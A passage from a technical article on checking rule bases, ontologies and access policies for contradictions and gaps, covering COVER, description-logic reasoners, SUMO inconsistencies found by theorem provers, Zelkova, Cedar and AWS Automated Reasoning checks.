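
COVER reports two missing cases, "not enrolled, no BSc" and "does not teach". Three of the eight possible combinations lead to no conclusion. Two of them are people who are not enrolled and have no BSc, whether or not they teach. The third is an enrolled person with a BSc who does not teach. COVER reports "does not teach" because no rule has it as a condition. That report includes the third combination, but it also includes non-teachers whom the rules correctly label Undergraduate or Staff, so the maintainer still has to work out who is actually missing.

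### What COVER found in systems already in use

Preece and Shinghal ran COVER on five knowledge bases built for NASA, 3M, Concordia University, the UK health service and Bell Canada. All five had passed their developers' tests and reached their users, but COVER still found anomalies, many of which were errors.

Two of the errors were in DISPLAN, the health service's program for planning patients' care. One rule concluded that a homeless patient would not be going home. Another set every category of the home assessment to "irrelevant" for homeless patients. "Going home" was itself one of those categories, so the program could give it both values, "no" and "irrelevant". Neither rule looks wrong by itself, and the contradiction depends on "going home" being in the list of categories, which is elsewhere.

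The other error came from an unfinished edit. DISPLAN had a rule that lucid patients have no problem with their mental state. Someone then introduced the idea of an irrelevant assessment and added two rules. One made the mental-state assessment irrelevant for lucid patients, and the other treated an irrelevant category as presenting no problem. The new rules made the old one redundant, but nobody had removed it. Preece and Shinghal take this as an example of how a checker can help during maintenance.

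Preece's *Building the Right System Right* later summarised the counts for four of the systems. NASA's, with 170 rules or similar units, had ten redundancies. The 3M system, with 230, had five redundancies, four conflicts and sixteen missing cases. Bell Canada's, with 1,060, had seven redundancies and ten conflicts. The counts are only a rough guide. For example, the summary lists no missing cases for Bell Canada's system, although the original paper discusses the one about the fuse.

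Some reports were much less likely than others to reveal an error because developers had often deliberately written a general rule as a fallback for a specific one, built a loop, or omitted a rule where the program was supposed to do nothing. The most useful checks, called integrity checks, were also the fastest. They look for broken connections, such as a condition that no rule or user can supply or a conclusion that nothing uses. Their running time grows in proportion to the number of rules, whereas the time to compare pairs of rules can grow with the square of that number and the time to trace chains can grow exponentially. Tracing chains was still feasible for all five systems because their chains were short. Preece and Shinghal suspect that most practical systems are similar, but they admit that their sample may not be representative.

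Preece and colleagues suggest running the integrity checks whenever someone has added a few rules, and the full check, which often takes several hours, only after major changes. Fixing simple errors first also shortens the later reports. If two rules lead to the same intermediate conclusion and two conflicting rules start from it, the full check reports two conflicting pairs of chains, although the fault lies in one pair of rules. But rule 5 passes every integrity check, because its conditions are findings and Staff is a declared output. A maintainer who waits for a major change before running the full check could therefore put the knowledge base into use with the clash still in it.

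In several experiments, researchers planted errors in knowledge bases to measure how many a checker would find. In *Evaluating Verification and Validation Methods in Knowledge Engineering*, Preece reviews one that the company SAIC ran on two systems for nuclear power. Groups using a checking tool found almost twice as many errors as groups without one, took 18% less time, and raised half as many false alarms. Groups using VERITE, an enhanced version of COVER, found 59% of the errors. The experiment did not compare these tools with running test cases.

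Researchers at the University of Minnesota compared a checker with tests based on a system's requirements, but the checker could only compare pairs of rules. It found 19% to 38% of the errors, depending on the stage of development at which the researchers had introduced them, while the tests found 62% to 92%. The system had only 41 rules and was small enough to test exhaustively, which favoured testing.

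A study at the University of Savoie planted a different set of errors in each of three copies of a real aerospace system with 207 rules. One tool checked for redundancy and conflict, another checked for missing cases, and a third generated test cases. Together they found at least 61% of the errors in each copy, and fewer than 29% of the detected errors were found by more than one tool. Three copies of one system are too few for a reliable percentage, but the small overlap is a good reason to run test cases even after a static check.

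### Engines for which the labels are wrong

KB-Reducer's test joins two environments and assumes that both conclusions still follow. That assumption holds only if reasoning is monotonic. Suppose the university's engine had a rule that removed Student from the record of anyone who became Staff. On their own, UniversityMember and Enrolled would still give Student, but adding Teacher would cancel it. KB-Reducer would then report a clash that Cara's final record would not contain.

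The labels also assume that the engine has all the findings before it starts and fires every rule whose conditions hold. An engine that asks questions as it goes might conclude Student and stop before asking Cara about teaching. The rules would still contradict each other about Cara, but the output would depend on which question the engine asked first. Preece and colleagues think the reports can be useful for such engines too, if users understand the assumptions behind them.

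Certainty weights cause a different problem, because a label lists the findings that support a conclusion but not how strongly they support it. If the rules support Student at 0.6 and Staff at 0.3, it is unclear whether they violate the ban. Preece and colleagues exclude such systems because the weights have no well-defined meaning in logic. EVA offered a limited check that could flag, for example, a risk rated high with 80% certainty and also low with 90% certainty.

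A circular chain of rules stops KB-Reducer before it can look for contradictions. If someone adds "Student gives Enrolled", rule 1 has to be one level above the new rule and the new rule one level above rule 1, which is impossible. KB-Reducer detects the loop but cannot compute the labels, so the clash between rules 1 and 5 stays hidden until someone breaks the loop. Loops can be hard to spot by reading. In DISPLAN, three reasonable-looking rules formed one: a patient needed extra support with mobility if no service was providing it, and this need led to an occupational therapist, who then counted as a service providing it.

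When rules include arithmetic, the check is no longer guaranteed to find every contradiction. No algorithm can decide every question about rules that combine first-order logic with arithmetic, so Boeing's version used quick approximate tests. If these tests don't detect that a combination of numerical conditions is impossible, the program may report a clash that can never happen. They can also cause it to miss real anomalies. Williamson and Dahl adjusted the tests whenever they found such a case, and considered the remaining mistakes acceptable given the errors the program found.

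## Testing a whole knowledge base with a logical reasoner

KB-Reducer and EVA follow chains of if-then rules. A logical reasoner accepts a wider range of statements, including definitions, and searches for a model, meaning a situation in which all the statements are true. To check whether rule 5 is safe, we can use a reasoner to answer three questions, which have different answers.

| Question | Answer with rule 5 added |
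|---|---|
| Can all the rules and constraints be true together? | Yes, for example if nobody is a member, enrols or teaches |
| Can each concept have a member? | Yes: Ada is a Student and an Undergraduate, Ben is Staff, and an enrolled member with a BSc who does not teach is a GraduateStudent |
| Do the rules and constraints stay consistent for every permitted input? | No, they fail for Cara |

Cara's findings UniversityMember, Enrolled and Teacher lead to the forbidden pair, so adding them as facts makes the set inconsistent, or "unsatisfiable". Without those facts, a maintainer who checks only for consistency and empty concepts finds no problem and puts rule 5 into use.

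*Towards Inconsistency Measurement in Business Rule Bases* (2019) proposes that a score for modelling errors should be zero only if the rules are consistent with every consistent set of facts from the rule base. A record that contradicts itself then does not affect the score, which counts only contradictions that depend on the rules. The score does not cover facts that nobody has entered yet.

### Searching all permitted inputs at once

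Checking one person takes little computation. For simple business rules with a given set of facts, *Measuring Inconsistency over Sequences of Business Rule Cases* (2021) proves that a program can decide consistency in polynomial time. The program applies the rules until they produce no new conclusions, then looks for a contradiction. The university has only twelve permitted combinations of findings, so a program could try them all, but each additional yes/no finding can double that number.

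A SAT solver can search for the bad input itself, if the maintainer writes the right formula. It isn't enough to combine the rules and the constraint on enrolment with the claim that somebody is both Student and Staff, because an implication allows its conclusion to be true even when its premise is false. The solver could return a person who has both labels but neither enrols nor teaches, and it could have returned that person before anyone proposed rule 5.

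The formula therefore has to say that a label applies only when some rule produces it:

- Student holds exactly when UniversityMember and Enrolled hold.
- Staff holds exactly when UniversityMember and Teacher hold.

Clark used the same device in the 1978 paper on negation as failure. Now the solver can make Student and Staff true together only by making all three findings true, so its answer describes Cara. Without rule 5, no rule produces Staff, so the formula makes Staff false for everyone and the solver proves that no permitted input violates the ban. It doesn't need to list the inputs to prove this, but the search can still take exponential time in the worst case.

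Circular rules make this translation unreliable. If someone adds "Student gives Enrolled", the solver can make both Student and Enrolled true for a member who has not enrolled, with each justified only by the other. It then reports a clash for a teacher whom the engine would never label Student. The formula needs extra conditions to rule out such circular support.

### How a tableau reasoner builds a model

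Ontologies also contain statements about relations between things, and one object can require the existence of others. A table of findings can't represent this. Many description-logic reasoners use the tableau method instead. They try to build a model piece by piece, and report a contradiction only if every attempt fails. Suppose the university has an ontology with four statements:

1. Only staff teach seminars.
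2. Every student-led seminar is a seminar.
3. At least one student teaches each student-led seminar.
4. No student is on the staff.

To find out whether a student-led seminar can exist, the reasoner proceeds as follows:

1. Create an object *s* and label it "student-led seminar".
2. Apply statement 2 and add the label "seminar" to *s*.
3. Apply statement 3. It requires a student who teaches *s*, so create a second object *p*, label it "student" and record that *p* teaches *s*.
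4. Apply statement 1. Because *s* is a seminar and *p* teaches it, add the label "staff" to *p*.
5. Apply statement 4. Because *p* is a student, add "not staff".

The object *p* is now both "staff" and "not staff", which is a clash. No step had an alternative to try, so no model contains a student-led seminar. The ontology as a whole is still consistent, since all four statements are true at a university without student-led seminars. It becomes inconsistent when somebody enters such a seminar as a fact.

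*A semantic approach to mapping the Provenance Ontology to Basic Formal Ontology* (2024) defines an ontology as coherent if all its concepts can have members, and requires both coherence and consistency when people link two ontologies. In Basic Formal Ontology (BFO), a general ontology for scientific data, nothing can be both a thing that persists through time and a thing that happens. If someone placed "plan" under both categories, it could have no members, but a consistency check might still pass until someone added a plan to the data.

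The student-led seminar fits one of the patterns that *GLaMoR* uses to produce faulty ontologies, in which one statement requires a link to something that another forbids. A second pattern, "OnlynessIsLoneliness", is harder to notice. Suppose the ontology says that only staff teach seminars, that only visitors teach seminars, and that no visitor is on the staff. A seminar without a teacher satisfies all three statements, so the reasoner doesn't need to create a teacher. It finds no clash until a fact or another statement gives a seminar a teacher.

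Some statements give the reasoner several alternatives to try. Rule 5, for example, is equivalent to "not a UniversityMember, or not a Teacher, or Staff". The reasoner starts from an object with Cara's three findings and tries each alternative in turn. "Not a UniversityMember" and "not a Teacher" contradict the findings, which leaves Staff. Rule 1 leaves Student in the same way. The object is now both Staff and Student, which the ban rules out, so the last branch closes. If any branch had stayed open, it would have supplied a model.

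A statement such as "every student has a mentor who is a student" could keep the reasoner creating mentors forever. Tableau reasoners prevent this by comparing each new object with earlier ones. In a basic description logic, if an earlier object has all the new object's labels, the reasoner stops expanding the new one, because whatever worked for the earlier object will work again. The search therefore always ends, so "no clash" is a definite result. *gUFO* (2026) reports that the reasoner HermiT found no clash in gUFO, an ontology of very general concepts. A separate tool that looks for common modelling mistakes flagged 39 cases in the same ontology. gUFO's developers explain all of them as deliberate choices or as the tool failing to account for an inherited statement.

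### The price of a more expressive logic

According to Tsarkov and Horrocks in *DL Reasoner vs. First-Order Prover*, description logics are generally decidable subsets of first-order logic. "Decidable" means that some program always finishes with the right answer. The more a logic can express, the longer the program may need.

| Logic | What it can express | Example | Worst-case time to test consistency |
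|---|---|---|---|
| EL, with disjointness | "and", "some" | Every seminar has a teacher | Polynomial |
| ALC | also "not", "or", "only" | Only staff teach seminars | Exponential |
| SROIQ, the logic behind OWL 2 DL | also counting, inverse relations, chains of relations, named individuals | A seminar has at most two teachers | Doubly exponential, even with perfect guesses |
| First-order logic | also relations among three or more things, and unrestricted variables | Two people who teach the same seminar in the same term share an office | No program can decide every case |

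Reasoning in ALC can take exponential time when the knowledge base may contain general axioms, which state that anything fitting one description also fits another, however complex the descriptions are. Klaus Schild derived this result in 1991 by showing that ALC corresponds to a logic for reasoning about computer programs. Yevgeny Kazakov established the complexity of SROIQ in 2008. In 1936, Alonzo Church and Alan Turing had independently shown that no program can decide every question in first-order logic.

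For a problem of size 5, exponential growth means 2<sup>5</sup>, or 32 steps, while doubly exponential growth means 2<sup>32</sup>, or more than four billion. At size 10, the first is 1,024 steps and the second is a number with 309 digits. Complexity theorists call the worst-case running time for SROIQ nondeterministic because it applies even to an imaginary program that always guesses the right branch. A particular ontology may be much easier to check than the worst case.

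Ontology developers still move to slower logics because the faster ones cannot express everything they need. In *Reasoning Support for Expressive Ontology Languages Using a Theorem Prover* (2006), Horrocks and Voronkov gave the example of an uncle, whom the description logics of the time could not define as the brother of a parent. Pan, Ren and colleagues found that none of the three fast sublanguages of OWL 2 could express the whole of FMA, a large anatomy ontology. One of the methods in their reasoner, TrOWL, replaces an ontology with an approximation in a faster sublanguage. If the reasoner then finds no contradiction, that result covers only what the approximation preserves.

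OWL 2 Full is a version of OWL with fewer restrictions, and its consistency is undecidable. Nobody had built a reasoner for it when Schneider and Sutcliffe (2011) wrote *Reasoning in the OWL 2 Full Ontology Language*. They translated a large part of OWL 2 Full's meaning into first-order logic and ran existing theorem provers on the translation, with promising results.

### Contradictions in SUMO

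A first-order theorem prover derives consequences from a set of statements until it finds a contradiction, runs out of new consequences or reaches its time limit. Horrocks and Voronkov adapted one such prover, Vampire, for large ontologies. They tried it on several versions of SUMO, a general-purpose ontology, and found that every version contained many axioms that made it inconsistent.

Their shortest published proof for SUMO concerns ListFn, a function that makes a list out of its arguments. The version of July 2004, with about 5,000 first-order axioms, implied three things that cannot all be true:

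- ListFn is a relation of variable arity, and it is also a "total-valued" relation.
- A relation of variable arity has no fixed number of arguments.
- Every total-valued relation has a fixed number of arguments.

The consistency check took Vampire 34.5 seconds with its automatic settings and 2.7 seconds with settings chosen for ontologies. Vampire had no specific query to direct its search, so it had to search from all 5,000 axioms. Horrocks and Voronkov therefore consider a consistency check harder than answering a query, which typically took Vampire less than a second.

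An ontology of terrorism with about 18,000 axioms contained a simpler mistake. Someone had given two attacks the same name, and the ontology recorded zero deaths for one and two deaths for the other. These two facts alone do not contradict each other in first-order logic, because neither limits an attack to one death count. A third axiom defined the figure as the number of victims who died, so together the three implied that 0 equals 2. The proof used essentially three axioms and took 1.7 seconds, but Vampire generated over 60,000 formulas while searching for it.

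Size soon became the main obstacle. In *Detecting Inconsistencies in Large First-Order Knowledge Bases*, Schulz, Sutcliffe and colleagues worked with a SUMO file of 55,588 formulas that earlier users had repeatedly corrected and believed to be consistent. Their tool picks a symbol, collects the axioms that help define the terms around it, and runs a prover on only this subset for a few seconds. If any subset is inconsistent, the whole file is inconsistent.

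The prover found contradictions in 653 of 48,600 tests. After removing duplicates, Schulz and colleagues had 67 sets of clashing axioms, and one axiom occurred in every set. It was supposed to define the union of two classes, but its author had written "instance" where "member" belonged. When Schulz and colleagues removed it, their tool found no more contradictions. The number of contradictory subsets is therefore a poor guide to the number of mistakes, as with the disjointness violations in Wikidata. A smaller experiment on OpenCyc, a general knowledge base, found two inconsistencies, one involving axioms that confused stretches of time with geographical regions.

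By 2022, SUMO had about 80,000 hand-written statements, which its developers' translation program expanded into more than two million formulas. In *Contradiction Detection and Repair in a Large Theory*, Pease and Schulz split these into 45,387 overlapping subsets and ran the theorem prover Vampire on them for over a day. Vampire found a contradiction with a 120-step proof. Under one axiom, anything located in an air stream is a gas. Elsewhere, SUMO implied that storms occur in the Southern Ocean, that storms have air streams and that every region has something physical in it. The prover used the United Nations as the physical thing, and SUMO implies that an organisation cannot be a gas. The axiom should have used "part of" instead of "located in", since a bird can also be located in an air stream.

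Pease and Schulz report that they typically find just a few contradictions a year, and that they find them mostly because improved provers can follow longer chains of reasoning. They also say that people have used SUMO productively while it still contained such contradictions. That is plausible for a prover that uses only axioms closely related to the question, but the observation comes from SUMO's own maintainers, who give no count of wrong answers.

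New statements are being added at a faster rate. *Formalizing Natural Language*, a short 2025 paper by Thompson, Pease and colleagues, reports that SUMO has over 230,000 axioms. It describes a system that uses a language model to translate policy documents into logic, adds the results to SUMO and runs Vampire to look for contradictions. The paper doesn't report how many contradictions the system catches, or how many mistranslations it misses because they contradict nothing.

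### Answers from a contradictory knowledge base

Any statement follows from a contradiction, so an answer from an inconsistent knowledge base may be worthless. A prover can reveal the inconsistency because it proves a statement by assuming its negation and looking for a contradiction. If the contradiction does not use that assumption, it comes from the knowledge base alone, and the proof is no evidence for the statement. Schulz and colleagues recommend checking for this, as do Pease and Schulz. The check can miss errors, because a proof can use the assumption and still depend on a false axiom.

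Another warning sign is that a prover can prove both a statement and its negation. With Cara's findings on file, for example, it can show that Cara is on the staff and also that Cara is not. *Sequent-Prover* (2026) describes a small language model trained to write logic problems for the solver Z3. On a puzzle with twelve facts and twelve rules about seven people, the trained model found that the premises ruled out both a hypothesis and its negation. It then tested the premises on their own and confirmed that they were inconsistent. Before training, the model had spent ten turns rewriting its input for the solver and repeating the same kinds of errors. This is one example from a transcript, so it doesn't show how reliably the model uses the method.

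### When a prover runs out of time

If a set of first-order statements is inconsistent, a suitable search will eventually find the contradiction, but nobody can calculate in advance how long it will take. If the set is consistent, the search may never end. So if a prover stops after an hour without finding a contradiction, the set could still be either consistent or inconsistent. *Commonsense Reasoning* (2019) describes the same uncertainty about queries. When a prover fails to answer a question, there may be no proof, or the prover may have reached its time or memory limit before finding one.

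In the tests on SUMO, 41,381 of the 48,600 runs, or 85%, timed out at the three-second limit. The prover established consistency for 6,566 subsets, but this does not prove that SUMO as a whole is consistent, because two consistent subsets can contradict each other when combined.

Schulz and colleagues also measured how much a search can miss. They took Mizar, a library of formal mathematics, and deleted the condition that a set is non-empty from more than 6,000 statements. One altered statement then implied that zero, which Mizar represents as the empty set, is not empty. They generated 3,600 subsets of the statements and repeatedly ran the prover E on them, for up to 30 seconds per subset. They restored the original version of every altered statement used in a contradiction.

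E had found 52 altered statements after seven rounds, and the next three rounds found nothing. In the eleventh round it found one more, after 29.5 seconds. Schulz and colleagues then gave the same subsets to Vampire, which found contradictions in 297 of them and led to 29 more altered statements. At least one altered statement still remained in 3,590 of the 3,600 subsets. Some of those subsets may be consistent, because a false statement causes a contradiction only when the subset also contains statements that conflict with it. But several rounds without a
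 find did not mean that the errors were gone.

A prover can also run out of time or memory before it shows that an ontology is consistent. Garbacz (2022), in *Foundational ontologies meet automatic theorem provers*, tested the first-order version of the Basic Formal Ontology (BFO), which has only 369 axioms. Mace4, a program that searches for models, ran out of memory while trying models with seven objects, although BFO's axioms require at least 35. Several other provers reached a limit of 999 seconds, and Vampire found nothing in an hour. When Garbacz removed the axiom that every universal (a general kind, such as "role") has an instance at some time, Vampire proved the rest consistent in under a second. The BFO website provides a model that proves the Common Logic version of BFO consistent, so BFO is consistent even though the provers could not show it within their limits.

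On TUpper, another general ontology, the prover Darwin timed out after an hour, but E and Vampire both found a contradiction. One axiom stated that every point in time comes before some other point. A second introduced a last point, which every other point comes before. The last point would then have to come before some other point that also comes before it. It would therefore come before itself, which a further axiom forbids.

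A model proves consistency, but it may be very small. Garbacz corrected a mistyped variable in UFO, an ontology for conceptual modelling, and a model finder then produced a model with a single object. This rules out a contradiction among UFO's axioms, but it does not show that they remain consistent once someone adds several different objects. Similarly, a model of an empty university does not show that the rules remain consistent once Cara is added.

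A proof also applies only to the version of the ontology that the prover received. SUMO's language goes beyond first-order logic, so a program has to translate it and may lose part of its meaning. Benzmüller and Ziener (2013) warn in *Automated Consistency Checking of Expressive Ontologies* that a consistent translation may still be unfaithful to the original. A prover's support for arithmetic can also be incomplete. Horrocks and Voronkov's adapted version of Vampire could establish that 2 + 3 is less than 6, but without an extra axiom it could not prove that no number is both below 2 and above 3.

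### Refusing statements that clash

A system can also check each new statement when someone enters it, and reject it if it contradicts the existing ones. Kuhn and Bergel (2013), in *Verifiable Source Code Documentation in Controlled Natural Language*, used this method to document software. Developers wrote statements in a restricted form of English, which a program translated into OWL and passed to a reasoner. Because contradictory statements were rejected, a knowledge base that started out consistent stayed consistent.

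In one example, no member of Group A may maintain any program class derived from "Handler". Everyone in Group B also belongs to Group A, and Brian is in Group B. The system therefore rejects a statement that Brian maintains "EmergencyHandler", which derives from "Handler" through another class. Whoever enters the statement may know nothing about the Group A rule, but they get the warning while they still remember why they wanted to add it.

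The check assumes that the older statements are right. Kuhn and Bergel tried their system on Mondrian, a program for drawing graphs, and loaded 23,341 statements extracted from its code. Mondrian's developers had planned for its central component, Core, not to depend on any other component. When someone entered "No component is used by Core", the reasoner reported an inconsistency. The statement matched the intended design, but the code had departed from it and Core used five other components. The system also answered questions, so the developers could ask which ones, and they changed the code. They fixed about ten such dependencies across the project. A system that only refused the statement would have left the fault in the code and rejected a correct description of the intended design.

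Sometimes the new statement is the problem. The developers later recorded that no method in the component Shapes uses Layouts. When a change to the code then broke this rule, the reasoner reported it and they corrected the code. The reasoner cannot distinguish this case from the one involving Core, because in both it has only the information that the statements clash and which one came last.

In the university example, the order of entry determines which statement the system rejects. If the facts about Cara are already on file when someone proposes rule 5, the system rejects the rule. If rule 5 comes first, the system accepts it, because the rules are consistent without Cara. When a clerk enters months later that Cara is a member and is enrolled, the system accepts both statements but then rejects the true statement that she teaches. If the clerk had entered her teaching before her enrolment,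 the system would have rejected the enrolment instead. Rejecting the teaching statement also hides the evidence against rule 5, because the file now describes Cara as a student who does not teach and gives nobody a reason to check the rule.

Refusing axioms that cause contradictions is even less reliable when the logic is undecidable. SUMO's maintainers once started with an empty ontology and added each axiom unless a prover showed that it led to a contradiction. Schulz and colleagues explain that this can fail once the ontology is too complex for every run to finish. A false axiom can enter because the prover ran out of time. A correct axiom added later may then shorten the proof of a contradiction enough for the prover to find it, so the system would refuse the correct axiom and keep the false one.

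## Checking access policies and written regulations before they take effect

An access policy is a small rule base that specifies who may do what to which file or service. Companies edit these policies every day, and a faulty edit can let a stranger read private files as soon as it takes effect. Policy languages are usually restricted enough that a program can answer most questions about a policy in a fraction of a second, so a check can run at every edit.

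The program is usually an SMT ("satisfiability modulo theories") solver, which works like a SAT solver but also accepts formulas containing numbers, text and network addresses. If it returns "satisfiable", it can supply values that make every formula true. "Unsatisfiable" means that no such values exist. A maintainer can therefore prove that a policy never allows something by having the solver search for a case in which the policy allows it and getting the result "unsatisfiable".

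### One edit to the exam folder

Suppose the university keeps its exams and their answers in one folder, with two rules about who may read them:

- Allow Staff to read any file in the folder.
- Deny Students the file answers.pdf.

The system refuses any request that no rule allows, and a deny rule overrides an allow rule. Someone notices that only undergraduates take these exams and changes "Students" in the deny rule to "Undergraduates". To find out whether the new policy allows anything that the old one refused, we write each policy as a formula that is true for exactly the requests it allows:

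- **Old:** Staff, and the file is in the folder, and not (Student and the file is answers.pdf).
- **New:** Staff, and the file is in the folder, and not (Undergraduate and the file is answers.pdf).

The solver receives "New and not Old". New requires a member of staff and a file in the folder. Old can then be false only if its deny rule applies, so the person must be a Student asking for answers.pdf. The new deny rule must not apply, so the person cannot be an Undergraduate. The solver returns this request:

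| Staff | Student | Undergraduate | File |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | no | answers.pdf |

Cara is an enrolled teacher with a BSc, so she fits the description. Testing the edit on Ada and Ben would have shown no change, because Ada is not on the staff and Ben is not a student. The new permission may be harmless while the folder holds only undergraduate exams, but not once someone adds the exam for a graduate course that Cara is taking.

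The opposite query, "Old and not New", checks for requests that the old policy allows and the new one refuses. The solver returns a member of staff who is an Undergraduate but not a Student. Under the university's rules every undergraduate is a student, but the formula omits this fact. Once we add it, the query is unsatisfiable, so the edit causes no new refusals.

Adding the ban on being both Student and Staff would be a mistake, because it would also make "New and not Old" unsatisfiable, and the maintainer would conclude that the edit gives no one new access. The ban only describes what the university wants. Rule 5 still gives Cara both labels, and Cara can still open the answers.

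### Zelkova's millions of checks a day

*Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT*, by Backes, Bolignano and colleagues, uses a similar example to introduce Zelkova, a program that compares access policies at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business. The first policy lets students read an exam and teaching assistants read both the exam and the answers. The second lets everyone read the whole course folder, except that students may not read the answers. The second policy allows everything the first does, but it also lets strangers read the answers, because they are not students.

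Zelkova translates a policy into a logical formula by joining all its allow statements with "or" and excluding whatever a deny statement covers. Each statement specifies the requester, action and resource it covers, and may add conditions such as a range of network addresses. Zelkova then sends the formula to three solvers at once and uses the first answer.

A security team can write the property it wants to check as another policy. For example, to check that people can read exams only from the university's network, it writes a policy that allows reading only from that network and allows every other kind of action. Zelkova then checks whether the real policy allows any request that this one does not. Any such request must be an attempt to read a file from outside the network.

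Zelkova also has built-in checks, such as whether a policy gives access to the public. This check must account for how the policy language treats missing information. Two policies in the paper both let anybody send messages to a queue if the message comes from a particular source. In the first, the request must name that source. The second uses an operator that means "if the request names a source, it must be this one". A request that names no source meets that condition, so anybody can send messages to the queue. A search for policies that allow "anybody" would treat the two alike, although only the second is public.

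A solver can check whether a policy is "public" only once that term is defined. *Projective model counting for IP addresses in access control policies* (D'Antoni, Gacek and colleagues, 2024) explains that Zelkova counts a policy as public if, among other conditions, it allows access from more than a set number of network addresses. Someone had to choose that number, and a policy that allows slightly fewer addresses passes the check.

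In 2018 Backes and colleagues reported that Zelkova ran between a few million and tens of millions of times a day. It answered 99% of a random sample of one million questions within 160 milliseconds. The company took these measurements itself, but they come from policies in daily use, so they are better evidence of practical speed than tests on invented rule bases. Wildcards in names make some questions much harder in theory, and Zelkova returns "unknown" if the solvers run out of time. The version in the paper could show that one policy was more permissive than another, but it did not yet return an example request like Cara's.

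Some services run Zelkova only after they detect that a policy has changed, when the new policy may already be in force. The conference talk *Stop Guessing and Start Proving* argues that checking before deployment is the most valuable use of formal methods, and that some customers could not use Zelkova directly for this. The speakers built a simplified version, but concluded that formal guarantees are probably unnecessary for this problem. A few well-chosen patterns may catch the most common mistakes, such as a folder open to everybody. But the message queue example shows that a list of patterns needs constant additions, because whoever writes it has to know about each unusual operator in advance.

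### Cedar, a language built for analysis

Zelkova's developers had to work with an existing policy language. AWS later designed a new one, Cedar, so that a solver could analyse it. *Cedar* (2024) describes a sound and complete encoding of policies into logical formulas, so a result about the formula also holds for the policy. One intended use is to check refactoring, in which a developer reorganises the rules without meaning to change who has access. The developer can use the solver to search for a request that the two versions treat differently. If there is none, the reorganisation has not changed access.

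*How We Built Cedar* (2024) adds that a solver can, in principle, always decide the resulting formulas. The translation has to reproduce some unobvious behaviour. For example, if a rule causes an error while Cedar is evaluating a request, Cedar ignores that rule. When the ignored rule is one that forbids something, another rule may allow the request. A translation that treated every error as a refusal would give correct proofs about a language other than Cedar. Cedar's developers also modelled the language in Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, and proved important properties of its design. They report that Cedar performs far better at answering requests than two other open-source policy languages, OpenFGA and Rego, but the comparison does not measure how long an analysis takes.

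Most development teams test policies with questions such as "Can Alice view this document?", as AWS notes in a post about Cedar's analysis tools. Such tests catch only the obvious problems. But people can also misjudge a policy's overall effect when reading its text. *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis* (Vatsa, Hall and Eiers, 2025) presents a tool that produces a readable description of the requests a policy allows. A language model simplifies the description, and the tool counts the requests the simplified version covers to check that it is close enough to the exact set. If it isn't, the user gets the exact version. In a user study, accuracy at reviewing policy changes rose from 39% to 93% on the hardest sub-task. The paper also reports that language models explain policies fluently but cannot reason precisely enough about what the policies allow.

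### Checking an action for every possible input

Programs also change cloud systems through actions with blanks to fill in, such as "create a storage bucket called X and send its logs to bucket Y", where a bucket is a container for files. *Actions over Core-closed Knowledge Bases* (Cauli, Ortiz and Piterman, 2022) shows how to decide in advance whether such an action preserves a security property for any X and Y.

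One approach describes the system in a simple description logic and divides the knowledge base into two parts. The core is the organisation's configuration file, which it treats as complete, so if the file lists no log setting for a storage bucket, the bucket has none. Outside the core, missing information counts as unknown. A security query can check either what must be true of the system or what may be true.

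Suppose the knowledge base states that a bucket used for logs cannot be public, and that an outside bucket called B is public. A developer tests the new action with a private bucket as the log destination, and it works. If someone later enters B, the action turns B into a log store and contradicts the knowledge base. The method of Cauli and colleagues would find this case as follows:

1. Fill in the blanks with every combination of objects in the knowledge base and new ones.
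2. Apply the action to a copy of the configuration.
3. Check that the result contains no contradiction and no missing setting that the specifications require.
4. Compare the answers to the security question before and after the action.

A new bucket could have any of infinitely many names, but buckets that nothing else mentions are interchangeable, so a few can stand for all of them, which leaves a finite number of cases to check. For a fixed action and question, the checking time grows polynomially with the size of the configuration, though it can grow exponentially with the size of the action. These bounds don't predict how many seconds a real system would need. The result applies only to the starting configuration, so if someone makes another bucket public, the developer has to run the check again.

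### Turning a written policy into rules

Many rules that people want to check exist only as prose, in staff handbooks and regulations. Someone has to turn the text into logic first, and language models now do much of this work. One commercial example is Automated Reasoning checks, part of AWS's Bedrock service, which tests a chatbot's answers against a written policy. According to the late-2026 documentation in AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* and AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts*, it works as follows:

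1. The customer uploads a document in English, of up to 50,000 characters.
2. Language models extract variables, such as "months of employment", and write if-then rules about them in a notation that SMT solvers can read.
3. A "fidelity report" links each rule to the sentences that support it, and scores how completely and accurately the rules cover the document. A separate quality report lists problems such as conflicting rules and unused variables.
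4. When the chatbot answers a question, several language models independently translate the question and answer into the same variables.
5. An SMT solver compares the translation with the rules.

| Result | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Valid | The rules imply the answer, given the facts in the question |
| Invalid | The rules contradict the answer |
| Satisfiable | The answer could be true or false, depending on something left unsaid |
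| Impossible | The facts contradict each other or the rules, or the rules conflict |
| Translation ambiguous | The models disagreed about what the text means |

The service reports these results but does not block an answer, so the customer's own program has to decide what to do.

AWS's *Troubleshoot and refine your Automated Reasoning policy* gives an example of a conflict that the quality report would flag. One rule makes every full-time employee eligible for leave, and another denies leave to anyone employed for six months or less. Under these rules, a full-time employee who has worked for three months is both eligible and not eligible. This is the same kind of potential contradiction as the one between rules 1 and 5.

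AWS suggests merging the two rules into one that makes full-time employees eligible for leave if they have more than six months of service. This removes the conflict, but no rule now denies leave to the three-month employee. If the chatbot says this employee is eligible, the result is only Satisfiable. Keeping the second rule as well would make the result Invalid without bringing back the conflict.

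Another example in the same guide contains a mistake that no consistency check would find. A source document requires "12+ months" of employment for parental leave, but the corrected rule requires more than 12 completed months. An employee with exactly 12 completed months meets the document's requirement but not the rule's.

A contradiction sometimes reveals a mistranslation. In *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, An, Bayless and colleagues tried Amazon's system on Ryanair's refund policy. The policy begins by stating that passengers who did not travel on a flight that operated get no refund, but later lists exceptions, including passengers whom the airline refused to let board. The language model turned the opening sentence into a rule without exceptions. When the researchers tested a correct answer about denied boarding, the solver returned Impossible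 and identified the two rules that clashed.

Since June 2026, customers have also been able to let the service revise the rules until they pass a set of tests (AWS, *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows*, 2026). This can save a lot of work, but the tests have to cover the cases that matter. For example, a test with an employee of two years would pass whether the threshold was "at least 12" or "more than 12".

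### What Amazon's 99% figure counts

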